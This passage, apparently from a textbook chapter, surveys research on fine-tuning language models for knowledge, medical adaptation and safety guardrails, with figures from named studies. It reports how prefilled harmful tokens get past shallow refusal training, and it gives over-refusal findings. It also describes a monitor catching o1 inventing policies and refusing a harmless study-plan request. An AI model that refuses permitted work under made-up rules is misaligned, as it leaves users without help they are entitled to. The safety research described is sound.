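To study this, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first had to find out which facts a model already knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions drawn from the database Wikidata. They asked the model each question in ten prompts, each with a different set of four example questions and answers. For every prompt they recorded the greedy answer, produced by always picking the most likely token, and 16 answers produced with some randomness in the choice of tokens. They then sorted the questions by how often the 170 answers to each were right.

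| Category | Greedy answers | Random answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

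The researchers fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. The test questions covered other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known answers but few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, the Unknown examples did no harm, and deleting them made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned every answer in the data, and its test accuracy had dropped. When half the dataset was Unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent.

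A simple equation described the pattern well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. If half the dataset is Unknown, learning all of that half leads to a drop of 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15 points, close to what the researchers measured.

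The damage also extended to types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where an unfamiliar place is could make the model more likely to give a wrong answer about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to each Unknown example training the model to produce an answer that its existing knowledge does not support, a behaviour that then carries over to other questions. In the most extreme run, where they trained the model only on Unknown questions, its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts was 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point and 55.8 per cent after 50 passes.

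A model trained on MaybeKnown examples scored 43.6 per cent overall, compared with 40.5 per cent for one trained on HighlyKnown examples, which cover facts the model already knew perfectly. Most of the difference came from test questions that the model had answered correctly only some of the time before fine-tuning.

The researchers also replaced every Unknown answer in the half-Unknown dataset with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right, and further training no longer lowered that accuracy. Over the whole test, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 per cent, while right answers fell from 43 to about 36 per cent. That seems a good trade for a legal or medical assistant, so examples that are bad for teaching facts can still help teach a guardrail.

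The study tested only one model, on very short answers. Each new fact appeared as a single question and answer, repeated in the same words up to 50 times during training.

### Paraphrases and retrieval on the same questions

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, had already tested whether more wordings of the same text help. They collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, a period after their three models' training data ended, and had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions about them. They continued pretraining each model either on the articles alone or on the articles plus ten paraphrases of each passage. They also tried retrieval from the same articles. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

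| Model | Before training | Trained on articles | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval only | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 82.6 |

Training on the articles alone raised two models' scores by a few points and made Llama 2 much worse. The paraphrases helped all three, but retrieval helped far more. Retrieval also worked better with the original models than with the fine-tuned ones, so the training seems to have weakened their ability to use a passage in the prompt.

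The test suited retrieval, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage and the search only had to find that passage. But retrieval also outperformed fine-tuning on older subjects that the models' pretraining data probably covered. On anatomy questions, for example, Mistral scored 55.6 per cent before fine-tuning, 57.0 per cent after it and 68.1 per cent with retrieval.

The models in this comparison are now old, but looking things up still has an advantage. In NitiBench+, the 2026 test of Thai law, a search tool nearly doubled the score of GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal.

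### Turning 1.3 million tokens into 455 million

Ten paraphrases may have been too few. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) went much further with a collection of 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. The collection was tiny by the standards of domain models, which usually train on billions of tokens.

Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps. A language model first lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. It then rereads the document and writes a new text about how two or three of these entities are related. Repeating the second step for many pairs and triplets produces many different texts about the same content. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times as many as the originals contained.

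Yang and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, a base model, on the new texts, with some general web text as replay. They tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents and compared it with retrieval.

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.49% |
| Trained on EntiGraph texts | 56.22% |
| Retrieval only | 60.35% |
| EntiGraph training and retrieval | 62.60% |

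Answering without the documents, the trained model achieved 80 per cent of the improvement that retrieval gave. Training and retrieval together beat retrieval alone, unlike in Ovadia and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points.

Training on the 1.3 million original tokens made the model worse. Plain paraphrases also did less well than EntiGraph, and the researchers stopped producing them at 38 million tokens because accuracy was rising too slowly. A paraphrase changes the words of a passage but usually keeps the same facts together, while EntiGraph also connects facts from different parts of a document.

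Suppose one page of a pharmacology book explains that drug A blocks an enzyme, and another that the same enzyme breaks down drug B. A model that trains on the book may learn both facts without learning that A raises the level of B. EntiGraph may pair A with B and write out the connection. Yang and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model of this process, which predicts

$$\mathrm{Acc}_t \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_{k}\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

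Here $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ is the share of all possible links between entities that the model has learned after $t$ rounds of rewriting. The sources state a share $p$ of these links outright, and a further share $C$ can be derived from chains of stated links. Derivable links differ in how likely they are to appear in any one round, and $\mu(k)$ is the fraction of them with chance $a_k$. A link with a chance of 0.01 is still missing after 100 rounds with 37 per cent probability, and after 200 rounds with 13 per cent. Progress slows because the remaining links are increasingly those with a low chance of appearing.

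The formula fitted the measured accuracies closely. It also implies an upper limit on accuracy, because rewriting cannot add anything that doesn't follow from the sources. In the simplified model, if the sources link each entity to two others on average, the language model can eventually learn about 63 per cent of all possible links.

Training on the synthetic texts also made the model less likely to invent facts. The researchers took one model trained on the original documents and another trained on the EntiGraph texts, trained both to follow instructions, and asked them to summarise documents from memory. When asked for more detail, the first model mostly added false claims, while the second added more of the important true ones with only a small increase in false claims. Training on new facts therefore doesn't have to cause the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found, at least when the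 facts appear in varied text. The developers of Thomson also rewrote legal documents for training.

Retrieval is still cheaper for a collection this small because it needs no synthetic text or training, but it doesn't guarantee a right answer. The search found the right document for 99.63 per cent of the questions, yet Llama 3 8B got about 40 per cent of them wrong. GPT-4 answered 86.09 per cent correctly when it had the whole document in its prompt, so most of the smaller model's errors came from how it read and reasoned about the text.

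### Medical models against the models they came from

Developers have built many medical models by continuing to pretrain general models on medical papers and guidelines, and have usually reported gains. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) checked these gains by comparing each of seven medical language models with the exact model it was built from.

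A model's score can change a great deal with the layout of a question, and the best layout differs between models. For each model and test, the researchers therefore tried up to 110 combinations of layout and example questions and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of questions. To account for chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win or a loss only when the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero.

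With three example questions in the prompt, the medical model won 12.1 per cent of comparisons, tied 49.8 per cent and lost 38.2 per cent. The extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), covered ten medical language models and added questions about doctors' notes on real patients.

| Test | Medical model wins | Ties | Medical model loses |
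|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples in the prompt | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after SFT on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after SFT on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The last two rows show the results after the researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the test's training questions. The medical models then had a consistent but small advantage in medical knowledge, averaging only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, nearly every pair tied.

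Many of the losses may have come from how the models answered rather than from weaker medical knowledge. The medical model BioMedGPT, for example, often refused to answer or produced irrelevant text. When the researchers allowed the models to output only the letter of an answer, the medical models won 16.9 per cent of the knowledge comparisons without examples and lost 14.6 per cent. Some had apparently become worse at answering in the right form while their medical knowledge stayed about the same.

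When the prompt contained no examples, the medical model Clinical Camel beat Llama 2 70B, the model it was fine-tuned from, in 87.5 per cent of the tests on clinical notes. Llama 2 70B, a base model, often failed to give a proper answer, while Clinical Camel's training data included conversations. When the prompt included three examples to show the format, Clinical Camel won none of the tests and lost two-thirds of them.

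### Why earlier papers found larger gains

Some developers had never compared their medical model with the model they started from. Others had used the same prompt for both. None of the papers Jeong and colleagues reviewed had tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

The researchers measured how much these choices matter by repeating the comparison with prompts that suited only the medical model and counting any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. On medical knowledge questions with no examples in the prompt, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0 to 74.2 per cent. Part of the rise comes from removing ties, because two equally good models rarely score exactly the same, and without ties each would win about half the time.

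The choice of prompt alone could reverse a result. With three examples and a separate prompt for each model, Clinical Camel beat Llama 2 on none of the medical knowledge tests and lost on 36.4 per cent. When both models used the prompts that worked best for Clinical Camel, it won on 54.5 per cent and lost on none. Apart from the choice of examples, the two models' best prompts for one test differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer", with asterisks for Clinical Camel and hash signs for Llama 2.

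Jeong and colleagues tested only questions with fixed answers, so the medical models might still be better at writing advice or discharge notes. They also used LoRA for the extra fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning might have produced larger differences. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### MedGemma

The best-documented case on the other side is MedGemma, a set of medical models that Google built from its general Gemma 3 models. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 4 billion and 27 billion weights. On MedQA, a test modelled on the US medical licensing exam, the smaller model scored 64.4 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for Gemma 3 of the same size. The test has 1,273 questions, so chance cannot explain a difference that large. The larger MedGemma scored 87.7 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent for its Gemma counterpart, but Google gave this MedGemma extra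 computation while it answered, which may account for some of the gap.

These gains in text came from distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's answers and the probabilities behind them, followed by RL on medical questions. The distillation questions included about 200,000 from existing medical datasets and another 200,000 that the larger model had written. Google left extra medical text out of continued pretraining because Gemma 3's general training data were already broad.

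The training data included MedQA's own training questions, so MedXpertQA, which Google kept out of training, is a fairer test of medical knowledge. On MedXpertQA, the smaller model improved from 11.6 to 14.2 per cent and the larger from 15.7 to 25.7 per cent. These gains are real, but it is hard to say how much of them comes from new knowledge, because distillation teaches both the facts in the teacher model's answers and its way of working through a question.

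Some of the other gains mean very little. On AfriMed-QA, a test of African medical questions, the smaller model's score rose from 48 to 52 per cent, but Google used only 25 of the questions, so the gain is one more right answer. On college biology, the smaller model's score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 per cent. On general tests outside medicine, both models' scores fell only slightly.

MedGemma improved most with images. Google trained the image-processing part of the 4-billion-weight model using over 33 million medical images paired with text, nearly all of them small sections of microscope slides. It then continued pretraining the whole model on a mixture containing 10 per cent medical images. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer version trained on more kinds of scan and more health records. The report also includes results for Qwen3-VL, a general model of the same size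 from Alibaba.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US exam questions) | 50.7 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 76.8 |
| MedMCQA (Indian exam questions) | 45.4 | 55.7 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 68.4 | 73.4 | 67.6 | 74.8 |
| PathMCQA (microscope slides) | 37.1 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 41.8 |
| EyePACS (diabetic eye disease) | 14.4 | 64.9 | 76.8 | 41.9 |

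Google tuned the prompts for MedGemma 1.5 by hand and noted that changing a prompt sometimes affected scores significantly. Jeong and colleagues' objection therefore applies to the smaller differences in the table, but prompt tuning can hardly explain the gaps of 28 and 35 points between MedGemma 1.5 and Qwen3-VL on the two image tests.

### What decides how much a model gains

Most of the models in Jeong and colleagues' study trained on papers from PubMed, a public index of medical research. Open datasets for general pretraining often include PubMed already, so the extra training may have repeated much of what the models had seen. By contrast, the slide images used to train MedGemma came largely from Google's internal collection, and such images are rare on the open web.

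More text helps little if the model has already been trained on most of it. Developers trained Meditron, one of the medical models in Jeong and colleagues' study, on 46.7 billion tokens of guidelines and papers. Without SFT on the task, neither of its two sizes beat Llama 2 on any medical knowledge test when generating free-form answers. After SFT, both sizes outscored Llama 2 on three-quarters of the tests, though such gains were small on average. Yang and colleagues used about a hundredth as much text and gained 16.7 points, because their questions concerned obscure documents that Llama 3 8B had learned little about. For facts this new, the amount of varied text mattered a great deal. Earlier research they cite found that a model may need hundreds or thousands of different presentations of a fact to learn it.

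The form of the data matters too, especially when the starting model is instruction-tuned. In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) trained small instruction-tuned models on the documents that a set of questions was based on. When they continued pretraining all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on news articles, its score for matching the wording of reference answers fell from 34.7 to 0.2. They also turned the same articles into requests and answers, such as a sentence with a missing phrase for the model to fill in. Training all the weights on these raised the score slightly, to between 35.5 and 36.8. The drop occurred with only one of two models and one of two datasets, and LoRA avoided it. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the small gains are uncertain.

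Training on data that resembles the test can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Google added 9,809 questions and answers about artificial patient records to MedGemma 1.5's training, and accuracy on held-out questions of that type rose from 67.6 to 89.6 per cent. On EHRNoteQA, another patient-record test that Google kept out of training, the score rose only from 79.4 to 80.4 per cent. Something similar may have happened when MedGemma 1.5 wrote diagnoses for whole microscope slides. Its score rose from 2.2 to 49.4, while Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.2. That score measures overlap with the pathologists' wording, and Google had used the same kind of score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model probably learned how those pathologists write as well as what the slides show.

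Finally, medical training adds less when the starting model is already strong. In Jeong and colleagues' study, BioMistral was the only medical language model that beat its starting model more often than it lost on medical knowledge, both with and without examples in the prompt, and that starting model was fairly weak. After SFT, medical models built on Llama 3 tended to show smaller advantages than those built on the older Llama 2.

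General models also keep improving while developers specialise older ones. MedGemma 1.5 is still based on Gemma 3, and it still scores below Qwen3-VL on exam questions after two rounds of medical training. MedGemma's lead on images may shrink too. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.7 per cent on the eye disease test in the 2025 report, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.4 per cent in the 2026 report, although the prompts changed between the two. For now, a clinic choosing between the two 4-billion-weight models would do better with Qwen3-VL for exam-style questions and MedGemma 1.5 for retinal photographs.

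## Training a model to refuse and to follow a policy

Fine-tuning is slow to teach a model new facts, but it can quickly teach it to refuse. LIMA partly achieved this with 13 examples. An organisation that needs a more reliable guardrail can add more examples, train the model on a written policy, or train a second model to check the first.

### A few hundred examples

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) measured how many examples it takes to teach a model to refuse. At the time, many developers were turning open base models into assistants with instruction data that contained little about safety. When the researchers did this with Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the resulting model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions.

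The researchers then took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from an earlier model. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe reply, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the replies by hand. They fine-tuned LLaMA with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 of these safety examples. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples and was much lower by 500 to 1,000, which is 2 to 5 per cent of the data. Even with all 2,000, the model scored within 0.4 points of the one trained without safety examples on three general tests.

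Models whose safety examples were all questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", more often than models whose examples were instructions. People often ask a legal assistant to draft something, so its safety examples should include drafting requests as well as questions.

Too many safety examples led to over-refusal. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained mostly on unsafe instructions and refusals may come to react to the words themselves. That would be a serious fault in a criminal-law or toxicology service, where ordinary work is full of words that also appear in harmful requests. Adding harmless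 requests with the same vocabulary and full answers to the training data might help, but the study did not test this.

### Critique and revision against written principles

A set of examples does not include the rule behind them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) started from written rules instead and had a model produce the examples. An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human ratings, had learned to evade sensitive questions because the raters rewarded evasive replies.

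The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The software then prompts the model to identify what is harmful about its answer, and the model writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When the software prompts it to rewrite the answer, the model advises against the idea. The software deletes the critique and pairs the original request with the new answer to make an ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) example.

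Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harm, and each round of critique and revision used one at random. Four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts produced about 731,000 revised answers. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on these, together with answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts to keep it helpful. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models skipping them made little difference. Using more principles made the answers more varied but not less harmful.

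The second stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model uses one of the principles to choose the less harmful answer. Its probabilities become the training target, so if it gives one answer 0.8 and the other 0.2, the target for the first is 0.8 rather than 1. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons, which used no human labels for harmfulness, and on 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness made by people.

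Raters found the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human judgements of harm. It almost never evaded a question. However, the raters were told to prefer an explained objection to an evasive reply, which favoured the new method. When trained for too long, the model also became harsh with some users and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

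### Existing law as the constitution

Bai and colleagues chose their principles informally, for research, and Thomson's developers also wrote a constitution. Some fields, however, already have rules that a legislature has debated and published. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) used articles of the French penal code in place of the principles.

They chose articles for five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud and abuse of vulnerable people. For confidential information, they used Article 226-13, which punishes people who disclose secrets entrusted to them through their profession. Gemini 2.5 Flash first sorts each request into one or more themes. The model under test answers the request, reads the matching articles, explains whether its answer could lead to a violation, and then rewrites the answer. One round is enough because the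 model receives all the relevant articles at once.

The researchers compared this with four rounds of Constitutional AI's critique and revision on 1,000 adversarial prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful.

| Model | First answer | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 | 29.5 | 21.8 |
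| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3 | 14.9 | 5.0 |

A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated more answers as harmful but ranked the methods in the same order. Statutory AI was also faster, taking 44 seconds per prompt with Gemini, compared with 101 seconds for the four rounds.

It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the law, because the statutory version also told the model to remove anything that could encourage harm "even in a fictional or creative context", and its sorting step matched each request to relevant rules, while Constitutional AI drew its principles at random. The researchers' preliminary evidence suggests that the full articles help more than the theme labels alone, especially with weaker models, but they treat the question as open. All 1,000 prompts fell within the five themes. No articles covered requests outside them, including some about assisted murder.

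The legal references also made some early answers sound almost rude, so the researchers added an instruction to be empathetic.

Delage and colleagues applied the law only when the models answered, without fine-tuning them. A developer could train the guardrail into a model by using the revised answers for SFT, as Bai and colleagues did with theirs. Penal law would still cover only part of what a legal publisher needs, because it can support a refusal to help with fraud but would not stop a model from citing a repealed statute.

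### Reasoning over the policy before answering

Constitutional AI uses its principles to produce the training data, but the principles themselves do not appear in the data. The model has to work out the rules from the examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text of the policy to a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers:

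1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The software puts the relevant part of the safety policy in front of each prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer.
3. Another model, which can read the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. The software removes the policy from the prompts. OpenAI then uses SFT on the prompts, reasoning and answers. The reasoning refers to the policy, so the model learns what the policy contains and how to apply it.
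5. RL improves the reasoning further, with rewards from the model that can read the policy.

People write the policy but do not have to write or label the answers. OpenAI (2024) compared o1, the first full model in its reasoning series, with the older GPT-4o in the o1 system card.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: safe answers | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from real users: safe answers | 94.5% | 98% |
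| Harmless prompts that look harmful: answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Requests with images: safe answers | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48% | 96% |

On text, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers and also refused fewer harmless requests, so it avoided the trade-off that Bianchi and colleagues had found. On images, its safety score was 3 points lower, but it answered twice as many harmless requests. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the policy. The test also consists entirely of prompts that look harmful, so the 6 per cent of harmless text prompts that o1 refused is not an estimate of how often it would refuse them in everyday use.

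A model that has memorised a policy can misremember it, as it can facts. OpenAI used a monitoring model to look for deception in 102,443 responses and found 91 cases in which the monitored model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one example, o1 refused to help a user write a study plan for a university application after comparing such help to doping in its reasoning. These cases made up only 0.09 per cent of responses, but a user who receives such a refusal has no way to know that the rule doesn't exist.

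In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the method works well for content policies. But he objects that the result can only be as good as the written rules, and that the method could entrench any mistakes in them. Readers of his post pointed out that rules can also conflict, as when every available action breaks one of them. Professional rules often conflict, for example when a lawyer has both a duty of confidentiality and a duty to report a crime.

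A newer variant, described in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), teaches this kind of reasoning earlier. A base model writes documents and reasoning about both safety-related and general requests, including the possible consequences of answering. The developers then continue training the model on the outputs they accept.

### From refusal to safe completion

OpenAI first used deliberative alignment to teach a model to decide whether to comply or refuse, a decision that depends heavily on what the user seems to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail, using two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance, one worded slightly more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral version in full and refused the other outright.

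Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user. The SFT stage is much like that of deliberative alignment, but the model learns to choose between three kinds of response. It can answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something else. In the RL stage, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, and training uses the product:

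$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is how well the answer complies with the safety policy and $h$ is how helpful it is. An answer can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose a user asks a legal assistant how people forge court seals, and the reward models give these scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
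|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Some detail on materials and methods | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| How courts detect forged seals and where to report one | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

If the reward measured only whether the model correctly refused, the second and fourth answers would do equally well.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On prompts with an unclear purpose, the safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers than the refusal version. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher on a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score by definition.

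A separate test with human reviewers is therefore more convincing. The reviewers saw pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote each answer and without being given OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and less helpful in 30 per cent.

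The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair showed a similar shift across the wider set of prompts. The controlled experiment's one setback was a small drop in safety on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

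### How far into an answer a refusal reaches

All these methods teach a model which answer to give, but they don't necessarily change how it would continue an answer that started out harmful. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in response to 96.1 per cent of 330 harmful requests. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the same requests, but only 2.1 per cent when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing the opening.

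Measurements suggest that this is largely what happens. The researchers compared the tuned and base models' probabilities at each position in a harmful answer, and the KL divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

$h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. If training lowers the first factor from 0.7 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the probability of the whole answer drops from 0.63 to 0.0009. The model looks safe, but once the first token is in place, the rest of the answer still has a probability of 0.9.

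Ordinary training data do little to correct this. People who write SFT examples don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RL, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a bad opening that training could penalise.

Qi and colleagues therefore built the missing examples from 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately, and otherwise they placed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learned to stop partway and decline. They also trained it on harmless requests paired with its own original answers, to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

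The researchers then gave the model the first five tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. The original model produced harmful text in 42.1 per cent of cases and the retrained one in 2.8 per cent. With 40 tokens, the figures were 57.0 and 4.5 per cent. In a different kind of adversarial test on the same requests, retraining reduced the rate only from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent. In a test of general usefulness, the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of a reference model fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

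Later work points the same way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer. For *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer. A linear probe on the model's internal states at those tokens could tell harmful text from harmless text, and more easily the further the answer had gone. The information is therefore present in the model while it writes, as it was in Laubrock's base models, but ordinary safety training does not make full use of it.

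### Fine-tuning a separate filter

Developers usually build an external guardrail by fine-tuning a language model as a classifier. The guardrail does not depend on how the main model's answer begins. IBM's Granite Guardian models, for example, flag harmful content and can also flag answers that the retrieved documents do not support, which matters in law and medicine.

Filters with fixed categories need retraining when an organisation adds a new kind of rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model from 2025, avoids this by reading a policy that the operator supplies and reasoning about it before giving a verdict. *RSafe* (2025) describes how to train a filter to reason about whether a text violates any category of a supplied safety policy. The operator can then name a new category, such as copyright infringement, and the filter will check for it.

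*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), a comparison from the software company Red Hat, describes a trade-off between the flexibility of using a language model as judge and the reliability of other methods. It compares cost and delay as well as safety. A filter that reasons at length delays every request it checks.

A filter's error rates can also be misleading, because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful requests, misses 5, and blocks 1,998 harmless ones. The share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

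$$\frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)f}$$

where $b$ is the share of all requests that are harmful, $c$ is the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. In the example, this comes to 4.5 per cent, so about 21 of every 22 blocked users have done nothing wrong.

| Harmful requests in 100,000 | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
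|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |

The same filter could suit a public chatbot that attracts a lot of abuse but be intolerable in a research tool for lawyers. Reducing false alarms would help the lawyers far more than catching the last five harmful requests.

Another option is to send flagged requests to a second, slower filter instead of blocking them immediately. If the second filter had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, the two together would catch about 90 harmful requests and block only 40 harmless ones. Real filters tend to misclassify the same requests, such as a toxicologist's question about poisons, so the improvement would be smaller.

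### Choosing a guardrail for a domain

Whether to train a rule into the model or enforce it with a filter depends partly on how often the rule changes. A publisher's ban on drafting documents in a judge's name is likely to stay the same for years, so a few hundred training examples, along with some harmless questions about judges and forgery, could cover it. Reporting restrictions on current trials change from week to week, so a filter that reads the latest list is a better choice for them.

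Safe completions suit fields where the same information can help or harm. A pharmacist may need to know which dose of a drug is dangerous, and a flat refusal could put a patient at risk. When a policy has many rules that affect one another, deliberative alignment makes more sense than training on separate examples, but it requires a reasoning model and a policy clear enough to reason from.

An organisation that plans to release its model's weights has to train the important limits into the model, because it cannot count on others to run a separate filter. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can use both training and filters. OpenAI did this with o1, training it to refuse harmful requests and using separate moderation models for the worst content.

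Training for preferred behaviour can also make a model worse at its intended tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that handled queries about company filings. Most of the training pairs favoured long, analytical answers. Accuracy barely changed at extracting details from filings and fell by 3.5 points at writing commands for a search tool, but it fell by 30 points on a task that required only one of five fixed labels. The training included an extra SFT term, as Thomson's did, which kept the preferred answers likely but did not prevent the drop in labelling accuracy.

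Yuan did not train or test refusals, and the experiment does not establish why performance fell most on the labelling task. It does show that, after preference training, an organisation should test its model on every task it performs, especially those with strict output formats. The organisation should also retest the guardrail after any further fine-tuning.

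## Thomson: changing the values of an open model

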